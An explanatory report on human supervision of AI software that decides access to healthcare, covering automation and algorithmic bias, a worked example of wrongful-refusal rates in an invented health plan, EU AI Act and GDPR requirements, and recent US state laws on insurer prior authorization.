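# Human supervision of AI in decisions on access to healthcare and similar services

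## What human supervision of decisions on access to care involves

Health insurers, hospitals and public agencies use software to help decide who gets a treatment, a benefit or a place in a care programme. Human supervision is any arrangement in which people can check, correct or stop such a system while it is in use. European Union law and most of the research call it human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and its output and intervene when professional judgment, a set criterion or the law requires it. Gaube and colleagues measure its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, which is a harder test to meet than having a person present.

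Lawmakers in Europe and the United States now require this kind of supervision for many decisions about care. They reason that software makes mistakes, some of which harm one group of people more than another, and that a person who knows medicine or the benefit rules might catch them in time. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human is unlikely, by itself, to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

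### The decisions at stake

Prior authorization is the approval that a patient or doctor must get from an insurer before a treatment if the insurer is to pay for it. It is part of utilization review, the process by which insurers decide whether to pay for what a doctor has recommended. Insurers defend prior authorization as a check on unnecessary treatment, but a refusal can be disastrous for the patient. *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the case of Amy Smith, a teacher from Kentucky with a rare bile duct cancer. Her insurer paid for her chemotherapy and for a long series of tests to establish whether she could have a liver transplant. When her doctors approved the transplant, the insurer refused more than once to pay for it before agreeing.

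Insurers approve most requests. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, collected the figures that large insurers had to publish for 2025. It reported in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) that insurers refused 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage (private plans within the federal programme for older and disabled people), 14% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 18% on the federal insurance marketplace. The median response time was about a day.

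Agencies use similar software to assess eligibility for benefits, for instance by comparing the income a person declares with the income on record. In triage, which sorts patients by urgency, a symptom checker may tell a patient whether to see a doctor. Babylon Health supplied one to a general practice service of Britain's National Health Service. The EDPS recounts that in 2018 the healthcare regulator for England raised concerns about its safety, including its failure to detect heart attacks. Insurers and hospitals also use risk scores to choose patients for care programmes. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) describes algorithms that identify patients at higher risk of hospitalisation, so that case managers can reach them before they get worse.

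Mistakes are easier to see in some of these decisions than in others. A patient whose insurer refuses a request learns of the refusal and can appeal, but one left out of a care programme because of a risk score may never learn that there was a decision to appeal against.

### From records to a recommendation

A prior authorization request usually contains a diagnosis, a proposed treatment and supporting records. Software extracts the relevant facts and compares them with the insurer's coverage criteria. Older software follows fixed rules, such as approving a treatment if the patient has a particular diagnosis and has already tried a particular drug. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* explains that newer tools learn patterns from the outcomes of past claims and use them to predict a coverage decision.

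Such a prediction is often a score, for example from 0 to 100, of how likely the request is to meet the criteria. The score has no effect until someone sets a threshold. If the threshold is 80, a request that scores 85 is approved automatically and one that scores 75 gets a recommendation to refuse. Raising the threshold to 90 means the system approves fewer unjustified requests but recommends refusing more requests from patients who qualify. Testing cannot settle which of these errors is worse, because that is a judgment about money and harm. The deploying organisation (the insurer, hospital or agency that uses the system) has to make that judgment or accept the one made by the developer, the company that built the system and put it on the market.

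The earlier choice of what the score predicts matters at least as much. A model trained on an insurer's past decisions predicts what the insurer used to do, which may differ from what its patients were entitled to. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues warn in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026) that such training can entrench old errors, because the model treats past refusals as correct.

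Mello and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 84% of large health insurers in 16 American states used AI for some operational purpose and 37% used it for prior authorization. They think AI could usefully approve clear cases, leaving medical staff more time for complicated ones. Insurers insist that AI never refuses care. UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer told reporters in July 2026 that AI does not determine approvals or denials, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Stacie Sutter, whose company handles billing for hospitals and doctors and so has a stake in the dispute, replies in the same article that this is technically true. But the software approves some requests without any clinician and routes the others to closer scrutiny, so it determines which patients risk refusal. Her point holds whatever the insurers' motives, because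 the clinician's decision begins only after the software has sorted the requests.

### Who supervises, and what they can see

An expert group advising the European Commission popularised the terms "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command" in its 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI. Writers use these terms loosely, so it helps to ask in each case who the person is and what they can change.

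Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision, according to the online text *Human Agency and Oversight*. In decisions on access to care, this person is the reviewer, a nurse, doctor or caseworker who checks an individual recommendation before it takes effect. An override is a decision by the reviewer that departs from the recommendation. The EDPS argues that a reviewer who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has made the process automated, even if the reviewer formally has the final say.

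Human-on-the-loop means that a person or team watches the system at work and can step in. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* uses the term only for watching in real time. Gaube and colleagues also describe a slower, "systemic" kind of oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and then retrain the model or redesign the task. A monitor is anyone who watches the results over many cases.

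A monitor can see failures that no reviewer could. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that an outside check of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians had been using the model throughout, but they saw its alerts one patient at a time and could not judge its error rate that way. Monitoring can come too late, however. As *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) discusses, reviewing a system's past actions does not change its outputs, so finding a fault in last month's figures does not help last month's patients unless someone reopens their cases.

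Human-in-command refers to the power to decide whether, when and for what purpose an organisation uses the system. A hospital board, an insurer's governance committee or the head of an agency may hold this power. A reviewer who no longer trusts the software can overturn decisions in the cases she reviews, but she cannot withdraw the software from use. Mello and colleagues think that AI may prove unsuitable for some of the more complex utilization review tasks until the technology improves, and only someone with the power to withdraw it can act on that view. Whoever holds this power also needs to know which systems the organisation uses. One large insurer had adopted 1,000 AI tools, a number at which Mello and colleagues consider meaningful oversight unrealistic.

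### Automation bias and algorithmic bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a wrong automated recommendation despite other evidence (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). The classic definition, by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, covers both errors, and *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes it in full.

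Sánchez describes an experiment on each type of error. In the one on errors of commission, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% when software suggested a wrong rating. In the one on errors of omission, readers detected 71% of certain cancers unaided but only 39% when they worked with software that had missed those cancers. Both experiments were small and contained far more software errors than a clinic would normally see, so they show that the tendency exists but give little indication of its size in daily work.

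In prior authorization, the typical error of commission is that a reviewer signs a refusal even though a letter in the file shows that the patient meets the criteria. In a care programme, errors of omission are the greater danger, because a nurse working through a list of high-risk patients has no reason to think of the people the software left out.

Algorithmic bias means that the system's own errors or outcomes are systematically worse for one group of people than for another. The best-known example in healthcare is a commercial algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care. Its developer wanted to find the sickest patients and used past spending on their care as a stand-in for illness. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients who are equally ill. According to KFF, Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white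 patients to receive the same risk score and reach the threshold for extra care. In a simulation that Sánchez reports, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs accurately, but its developer had chosen the wrong thing to predict, and the staff who used the scores could not see that choice.

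The two biases can compound each other. If wrong recommendations mostly affect one group, a reviewer who tends to follow recommendations will let through errors that mostly harm that group, even if she has no prejudice of her own.

### An invented health plan

These errors can be counted in a hypothetical health plan that receives 10,000 prior authorization requests a month, each from a different person, with 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. Software approves 7,000 automatically and recommends refusing the other 3,000, which go to human reviewers. Of those recommendations, 600 are wrong because the person meets the plan's criteria. For simplicity, the example assumes that every automatic approval is right.

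| Invented health plan, one month | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Automatic approvals | 5,900 | 1,100 | 7,000 |
| Recommendations to refuse | 2,100 | 900 | 3,000 |
| Wrong recommendations to refuse | 330 | 270 | 600 |
| People who meet the criteria | 6,230 | 1,370 | 7,600 |
| Wrongful-refusal rate before human review | 5.3% | 19.7% | 7.9% |

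A wrongful refusal is a refusal of care or a service to someone who meets the criteria for it. The wrongful-refusal rate is the share of people who meet the criteria and get a refusal all the same. To calculate it, one first needs the number of people who qualify. These are the people with a (correct) automatic approval plus those whom the software wrongly marked for refusal:

- Group A: 5,900 + 330 = 6,230 qualifying people, and 330 ÷ 6,230 = 5.3%.
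- Group B: 1,100 + 270 = 1,370 qualifying people, and 270 ÷ 1,370 = 19.7%.

If the reviewers accepted every recommendation, a qualifying member of group B would be nearly four times as likely to go without care as a qualifying member of group A. The overall figure of 7.9% doesn't show this gap because most requests come from group A. The raw counts don't show it either, because more of the wrong recommendations concern group A (330) than group B (270).

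Comparing overall refusal rates would also mislead. The software recommends refusing 26% of requests from group A and 45% from group B, but part of that gap would remain even if it made no mistakes, because in this invented plan a smaller share of group B's requests meets the criteria (68.5%, against 77.9% for group A). Only a comparison of refusal rates among people who qualify isolates the errors.

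One in five of the recommendations a reviewer receives is wrong, and she cannot tell from the file which ones. Reviewers' catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations they correct. The number of people who go without care falls from all 600 at a catch rate of zero to none at 100%.

Unlike the invented plan, real insurers don't know how many of their recommendations are wrong, and appeals reveal only some of the errors. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that these insurers refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, so insurers reversed about 9% of all their refusals. The figures don't show how many of the uncontested refusals were also wrong. Not every reversal proves a mistake by the insurer either,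 since, as KFF points out, the original request may have lacked the necessary documents.

What happens to the 600 people in the invented plan depends on three questions that anyone setting up human supervision, or judging whether it is real, has to answer. What does a supervision requirement demand of the reviewer and the organisation? If the reviewer misses a wrongful refusal, should the reviewer, the insurer or the developer be held responsible? Can training teach supervisors to catch bias, including bias that can't be seen in any single file?

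## What European law requires of the person and the organisation

Two European laws are relevant to the supervision of decisions about care. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone. The AI Act covers the supervisor's role in more detail, but its oversight duties do not apply before December 2027, and refusals by private insurers may never be covered by them.

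The Act divides responsibility for human supervision between the developer (the "provider", under Article 14) and the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer", under Article 26).

### What the developer must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026, when amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect. Under paragraph 1, the developer must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

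Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This covers normal use and misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee, such as a benefits office treating a fraud warning as proof of fraud. Paragraph 2 puts most emphasis on risks that persist even though the developer has met the Act's other requirements. The legislators therefore treated the supervisor as a last safeguard against errors that better data and testing had failed to remove.

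Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The developer can build these measures into the software, specify measures for the deploying organisation to carry out, or do both. For example, it might build a screen that shows the page of the medical record behind each recommendation, and instruct the insurer to have a nurse read that page before any refusal. Either way, the developer draws up the plan, often without having seen the staff or caseload of the organisation that will follow it.

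Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its supervisors to do:

- (a) They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results. In a guide that has no legal force, AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, suggests showing benefits officials how accurate the predictions have been and whether similar families receive similar ones.
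- (b) They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly if the system makes recommendations to people who then decide.
- (c) They must be able to interpret the output correctly. A reviewer who sees a score of 75 has to know, for example, that it concerns the coverage criteria and not how ill the patient is.
- (d) They must be able to decide against using the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
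- (e) They must be able to intervene in its operation or stop it, with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The last of these is harder to apply in a benefits office than on a factory floor. If someone halts prior authorization software and nobody takes over the queue, patients wait for treatment, so a safe state would have to include staff who can process requests by hand.

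Paragraph 4 requires only that reviewers have the five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not oblige them ever to override the system's output, and it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch.

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must each verify an identification made by the system before an organisation acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities. No such rule exists for healthcare, so under Article 14 one person's check is enough to refuse a treatment.

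The text of Article 14 does not say that a person must check each decision. AESIA nevertheless recommends such checks for high-risk systems generally, because damage to someone's rights may be hard to reverse. In its example of software that proposes amounts of family aid, an official validates every amount. An organisation that relied on monitoring alone would have to explain why that was proportionate to the risk.

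### What the organisation must put in place

Article 26(2) requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The quotation is from the European Commission's *Article 26*, which gives the wording from before the July amendments. A clerk without medical knowledge lacks the competence to judge a cancer treatment, while a nurse who needs her manager's permission for every override has the competence but lacks the authority.

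Article 26 also requires the organisation to follow the developer's instructions and monitor how the system operates. If it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities. It must keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Otherwise, a patient would be unlikely to know to ask how the system was supervised.

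Within these limits, Article 26(3) leaves the organisation free to arrange its own resources. Neither article sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time per file. An insurer could appoint an experienced doctor with full authority and still give her more files than she can read. In *Better together*, a legal analysis of oversight and fairness, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue that the Act only partly supports its own aims, and they give its lack of provisions on organisational oversight as one reason.

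Article 4 sets a separate duty on AI literacy, meaning that staff know enough about AI to work with it. The July amendments weakened this duty. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that developers and deploying organisations must still take measures to support their employees' AI literacy, but need not guarantee that each individual reaches a certain level. This change applies only to Article 4. Article 26(2) still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the competence and training their task demands, so an insurer could not answer a complaint about an untrained reviewer by pointing to an optional course.

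### Which decisions about access are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and point 5 covers essential services. In the published version (European Union, 2024), point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and point 5(d) covers emergency calls and the triage of emergency patients.

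In *Essential Services*, the European Commission tries to draw the boundaries with examples, which reflect draft guidelines from May 2026. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the draft is not binding but will influence how national authorities read the law, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

| Use of the software | Commission's draft position |
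|---|---|
| A public authority assesses eligibility for benefits | High-risk, 5(a) |
| A local authority ranks people for scarce hours of home care | High-risk, 5(a) |
| An insurer predicts medical costs in order to set health premiums | High-risk, 5(c) |
| An emergency department prioritises patients, without clinical assessment by the software | High-risk, 5(d) |
| A health insurer checks whether a claim is valid under the policy | Outside 5(c) |
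| Software finds people who need preventive care, without affecting their access to it | Outside 5(a) |
| Software summarises medical reports that a case handler must also review | Within 5(a), but exempt |

The fifth row matters most for prior authorization. The Commission reasons that checking a claim against the policy, or calculating the payment, differs from assessing a person's risk or setting a price. It accepts that the outcome might affect what people get from their insurance. The Commission's examples cover claims made after the insured event and do not include prior authorization, which comes before treatment. But prior authorization software makes the same kind of check against the policy's terms, so a private insurer would have a good argument that its system is not high-risk.

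An insurer that decides on behalf of a public authority could not make that argument, because point 5(a) covers such insurers. If the invented health plan from the previous section operated in Europe, the AI Act would require human supervision of its software only if the plan were acting for a public authority, even though the software could produce the same 600 wrong recommendations a month either way.

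The Commission considers that software used by public bodies can be high-risk even if it only sorts cases. A system that flags applications for sickness benefits as possibly fraudulent is high-risk, even though a case handler investigates each one, because the flag can lead to delay or refusal. Software that assesses which healthcare applications an external body should examine in depth is also high-risk. By this reasoning, a public authority that used a risk score to choose patients for a care programme would probably need to supervise the scoring system under the Act, because the score would influence who gets access.

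The exemption in the last row depends on Article 6(3), which covers systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The Commission exempts systems that summarise medical reports because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A chatbot that supplies facts such as an applicant's age is also exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's case is high-risk.

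But a busy case handler may read only the summary, and if it leaves out the sentence that would have qualified the patient, she commits an error of omission. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, raise a similar objection to another exemption in the same provision. People may rely too much on software meant only to support them, and the developer decides whether the exemption applies, with no prior check by an authority. Exempt systems are not subject to Article 14, which contains the warning about automation bias. The exemption therefore depends on careful human review in cases where the law no longer requires anyone to make that review possible.

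### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk AI apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I. These products include medical devices, so the later date may apply to a triage tool that makes a clinical assessment. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready.

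It also describes a transitional rule that could matter more than the delay. A high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The rule is stricter for systems meant for public authorities. A private insurer that starts using pricing software in 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to provide the supervision that Article 14 describes.

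The delay was partly due to late standards. A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into technical specifications, and a developer that follows the standard is presumed to comply with that requirement. The standard for oversight, EN 18229-1, was still under development in February 2026, according to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) by VDE, the German association for electrical engineering. VDE expects it to cover technical measures in the system, measures for the deploying organisation and the competence that supervisors need. Until it is published, developers have to work out for themselves what "effectively" means, with help from guides such as AESIA's.

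### When a score counts as the decision

The GDPR already applies to both private insurers and public authorities. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone an expensive treatment would normally meet that condition.

Despite this right, an organisation may automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Decisions based on health data may be automated only with the person's explicit consent or for a substantial public interest with a basis in law. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

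An organisation can avoid these requirements if a human makes the decision. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed how much that human has to do. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman's ability to repay a loan, and a lender turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers took the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have had to explain the score to the woman, and the lender could not have done so.

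The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment broadly. On their reading, a decision is automated if the automated step was decisive for the outcome, even if the person responsible had real as well as formal power to decide otherwise. An organisation could therefore meet Articles 14 and 26(2) of the AI Act, with trained reviewers who know about automation bias, and still be taking automated decisions under the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities were more hopeful in 2021, suggesting that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22 of the GDPR.

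The judgment fits a health insurer that buys scores from another company better than one that calculates its own. When the insurer calculates its own scores, only one organisation is involved, and the question is whether its reviewers contribute anything, which is close to the test the EDPS proposes.

The Court gave no figure for how much reliance on the software is too much, and a high rate of agreement with it would not prove much by itself. In the invented health plan, 2,400 of the 3,000 recommendations to refuse are correct. A team of reviewers who made no mistakes would therefore follow the software in 80% of these cases, while a team that approved every recommendation would follow it in 100%. The plan can tell these teams apart only if it knows which recommendations were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision.

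### Whose measure of fairness binds the supervisor

The AI Act requires supervisors to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that oversight must therefore address biased outcomes as well as technical faults, though they concede that this may be a high expectation. The Act gives supervisors little guidance on how to do this. Corrêa and colleagues count five mentions of fairness in its 144 pages and no definition in the binding text. A recital in the explanatory preamble associates fairness with equal access, gender equality and the absence of discriminatory impacts.

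Developers must document foreseeable sources of discrimination and the system's accuracy for particular groups. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from research on hiring, in which a developer promises that its software will select candidates from each group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The software then selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the developer's test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The supervisor might reasonably judge that the selection was fair.

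Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the developer's measure does not bind the supervisor. She would have to consider EU non-discrimination law, in which courts have relied more on context and their own judgment than on statistics. This seems right, since a developer should not be able to settle what a fundamental right means by choosing a convenient formula. No court has tested the argument under Article 14, whose duties do not yet apply. The argument also leaves the supervisor in an awkward position, because the legal standard, unlike the developer's, gives her no number to work with.

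The choice of measure can reverse the verdict, as the invented health plan shows when one applies the same 80% rule to it. These are the software's results before any human review:

| Invented health plan, one month | Group A | Group B | B compared with A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approvals as a share of all requests | 73.8% | 55.0% | 75% |
| Approvals as a share of people who meet the criteria | 94.7% | 80.3% | 85% |
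| Wrongful refusals as a share of people who meet the criteria | 5.3% | 19.7% | 3.7 times as high |

The system fails the 80% rule if the developer counts approvals among all requests. It passes if the developer counts only people who qualify, even though that comparison is better for finding errors. The third row covers the same people as the second but shows an almost fourfold gap between the groups. A developer that wanted its system to look fair could choose the second row without reporting any false numbers.

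These percentages don't appear in individual files, so an organisation that appoints reviewers but no monitor has nobody who can apply them. Article 14 doesn't distinguish between the two roles, but to protect people from discrimination, as paragraph 2 requires, an organisation will usually need both.

### How anyone could prove a breach

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, not the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust software even when it is more accurate than they are. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that the legislators preferred human error to a transfer of power to machines. In prior authorization that preference mostly favours patients, since a reviewer who overrides too many recommendations to refuse will approve some treatments that the policy doesn't cover.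 But if the software recommends granting a benefit, a reviewer who distrusts the software may refuse someone who is entitled to the benefit.

The developer's duty under Article 14(4)(b) is open to dispute. A developer could read it as a duty to inform and add a paragraph on automation bias to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because paragraph 1 requires effective oversight, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour does not make oversight effective. Their argument has force, but the wording is about enabling people "to remain aware", and a developer facing a substantial fine would certainly argue that its warning had done that.

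The division of duties causes a further problem. Automation bias depends partly on the interface, which the developer controls. It also depends on workload, tiredness, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions, and these are mostly in the hands of the deploying organisation. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only among the developer's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that the "necessary" training and support include whatever the organisation can do against the bias. Without that reading, an insurer that gave its reviewers far too many files could blame the software's designers for the result. (Who pays for the resulting harm is a separate question of liability.)

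Awareness is also hard to prove, because it is a state of mind and a single bad decision reveals little about it. A reviewer who signs a wrongful refusal may have deferred to the software, or she may have misread the file and would have refused without it. Researchers separate these explanations by comparing many decisions made with and without the software's advice, but repeating such an experiment for a lawsuit would usually cost too much. Someone would also have to establish the right answer in each case, which is feasible where a policy requires a patient to have tried a certain drug first, but much harder where an official has discretion or the dispute is about fairness.

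For now, Laux and Ruschemeier see expert testimony as the only practical route. A psychologist could study what the organisation told its reviewers and how it organised their work, and check the time stamps of their decisions. If the logs showed that a reviewer had refused forty complicated requests in ten minutes, the psychologist could conclude that she hadn't read them without knowing her state of mind. But the logs must still exist when the dispute arises, and the Act's six-month minimum for keeping them may be too short for a patient who first goes through an insurer's internal appeals.

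Laux and Ruschemeier would like the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that developers, and ideally deploying organisations, would have to keep up with the evidence on what reduces it. They also mention testing each oversight arrangement for the bias, though they doubt that European legislators would impose the cost of testing every high-risk system. AESIA already recommends a version of this, a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs in a test environment to see whether staff notice. An organisation that kept the results would already have evidence of whether its reviewers notice errors if it were later accused of a breach.

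## What American law requires before care is refused

American states have regulated decisions that the EU's AI Act may not cover. Since 2024, a growing number have passed laws on how private health insurers may use software when they refuse care. Most of these laws require a person to take part in the refusal, but they differ in how much that person must do. Some require a clinician to look at the case, and others also require the clinician to reach her own view of it.

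### California's Physicians Make Decisions Act

California's law, in force since January 2025, became a model for several others. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) keeps an older rule that only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case, may refuse or modify a request on the grounds that the treatment isn't medically necessary. The rule doesn't cover refusals on other grounds, such as a policy that excludes the treatment altogether.

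SB 1120 adds that software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional must decide by reviewing and considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

The ban on delay could cause insurers the most trouble. In the invented health plan, the 3,000 patients whose requests go to reviewers wait longer because of how the software sorted them. An insurer would answer that the delay comes from the human review, which the law requires. Either way, the insurer must decide within five business days of receiving the information it needs, or within 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious danger.

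Software may probably approve requests lawfully, though the law is less clear on this point. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, which would rule out automatic approvals if read literally. But that sentence refers back to the rule on refusals, and another provision implies that ordinary staff can approve requests.

SB 1120 also requires the software to use the patient's own history, the circumstances that the treating doctor describes and other relevant facts in the medical record. It may not rely solely on a group dataset. If most patients leave a rehabilitation clinic within 14 days of a certain operation, for example, the software could not recommend ending payment on day 15 for that reason alone. But any model trained on past claims draws on group data, and the software may still rely heavily on such data because SB 1120 sets no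 minimum weight for the facts about the individual.

Several further duties fall on the insurer:

- It must ensure that the software does not discriminate, directly or indirectly, in violation of state or federal law, and that staff apply it fairly.
- It must open the software to inspection by the state regulator.
- It must periodically review the software's performance, use and outcomes, and revise them to make the software as accurate and reliable as possible.
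- It must describe the use and oversight of the software in its written policies, which it files with the regulator and discloses to the public on request.

The duty of periodic review gives an insurer a reason to appoint a monitor as well as reviewers. But the insurer doesn't have to calculate outcomes separately for different groups of patients, so the invented plan could review its overall wrongful-refusal rate every month and never discover the gap between groups A and B.

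The software must also not "directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee", a duty so broad that it is hard to interpret. If it were applied literally, an insurer would breach it whenever a wrong recommendation led to a wrongful refusal, however carefully the reviewer had worked. A regulator is unlikely to apply it that way, since no software could meet such a standard.

The insurer must also give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal. A reviewer who signs a refusal without reading the file may therefore have to explain it to the treating doctor, who knows the patient.

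### How later state laws differ

Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) shows that other states have quickly followed California. The table compares California's law with six later ones, five of them from 2026.

| Law | Who must take part | What that person must do | Disclosure of AI use | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Licensed physician or other competent health professional | Consider the doctor's recommendation, the history and the circumstances | In the insurer's written policies | January 2025 |
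| Washington SB 5395 | Licensed physician or health professional | Consider the same three things | Share of refusals involving AI, to the regulator | June 2026 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Review each refusal with independent medical judgment | None | July 2026 |
| Indiana HB 1271 | Any employee or contractor, and only for reduced payments | Review the medical record | When AI is used to refuse a request or reduce a payment | July 2026 |
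| Iowa HF 2635 | Clinician in the same or a similar specialty | Make the decision and sign the reasons | None | AI rule July 2026, specialty rule January 2027 |
| Georgia SB 444 | A clinical peer | Participate in the review | None | January 2027 |
| Utah SB 319 | Someone who knows the condition or consults a specialist | Use independent medical judgment, with one exception | To the regulator, doctors and patients | January 2027 |

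Indiana sets the weakest requirement for human review. The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) deals mainly with downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. An insurer may not use software as the sole basis for downcoding a claim on grounds of medical necessity unless an employee or contractor has reviewed the medical record. The reviewer does not need a medical licence. For prior authorization, the act requires only that the insurer disclose its use of AI.

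Georgia requires a clinician to take part before care is refused, but her role is vague. Under the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444*, software may issue a refusal only after a review in which a clinical peer "participates", and it may not "supersede" her judgment. An earlier draft instead barred software from being the "sole basis" of a refusal. The final wording guarantees that a clinician is present, which the draft did not clearly do. But a clinician can participate in a review without deciding its outcome, and the ban on superseding her judgment does little if she never forms one.

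**The reviewer must know the field.** The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) allows AI to do the initial review but not to be the sole basis for refusing, delaying or downgrading a request on grounds of medical necessity. For requests made from January 2027, only a physician in the same or a similar specialty, with the training to treat the condition, may refuse another physician's request. The insurer's review organisation must attest to this in writing. If the doctor asks to speak with a qualified reviewer, the conversation must take place within seven business days of the notice of refusal. A different reviewer must handle any appeal. A specialist is better able to recognise a wrong recommendation, but only if she reads enough of the file.

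**The medical director must exercise independent judgment.** The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal of a claim or prior authorization request individually before the insurer refuses it on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on recommendations "from any other source". The bill does not mention AI, but this wording covers recommendations from machine learning models, older rule-based programs and nurses. According to a summary by the Arizona Legislature (2025), the medical director already had to sign written refusals before this law, so legislators presumably thought a signature was not enough.

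If the invented plan operated in Arizona and a medical director spent ten minutes exercising independent judgment on each of the 3,000 refusals recommended every month, the reviews would take 500 hours a month, the work of roughly three full-time employees. The law sets no minimum review time, so the plan could meet its deadlines by spending less time on each file.

The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) use Arizona's language but add an odd exception. A reviewer who lacks knowledge of the patient's condition must consult a specialist, and then appears to be exempt from the duty to exercise independent medical judgment. She still may not rely solely on anyone's recommendation, presumably including the specialist's. The exception makes sense if the specialist exercises that judgment instead, but the text doesn't require the specialist to read the file.

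The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) combines elements of several approaches. It follows California on who may refuse care and what that person must consider. It expressly allows algorithms to approve requests but forbids using them to refuse care without human review. Insurers must tell the patient and the doctor the credentials and specialty of the clinician who oversaw a refusal. They must also base their criteria on evidence and keep them open to revision as new findings emerge about whether the criteria suit groups including Black and Indigenous people. This could lead insurers to correct a biased criterion before any reviewer has to apply it.

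Washington State defines AI as machine learning and related technologies, so its requirements to prevent discrimination and review the software's performance may not cover a program that follows fixed rules. California's requirements apply to any "algorithm, or other software tool". Washington's regulator can audit an insurer's policies and procedures for using AI, while California's can inspect the software itself.

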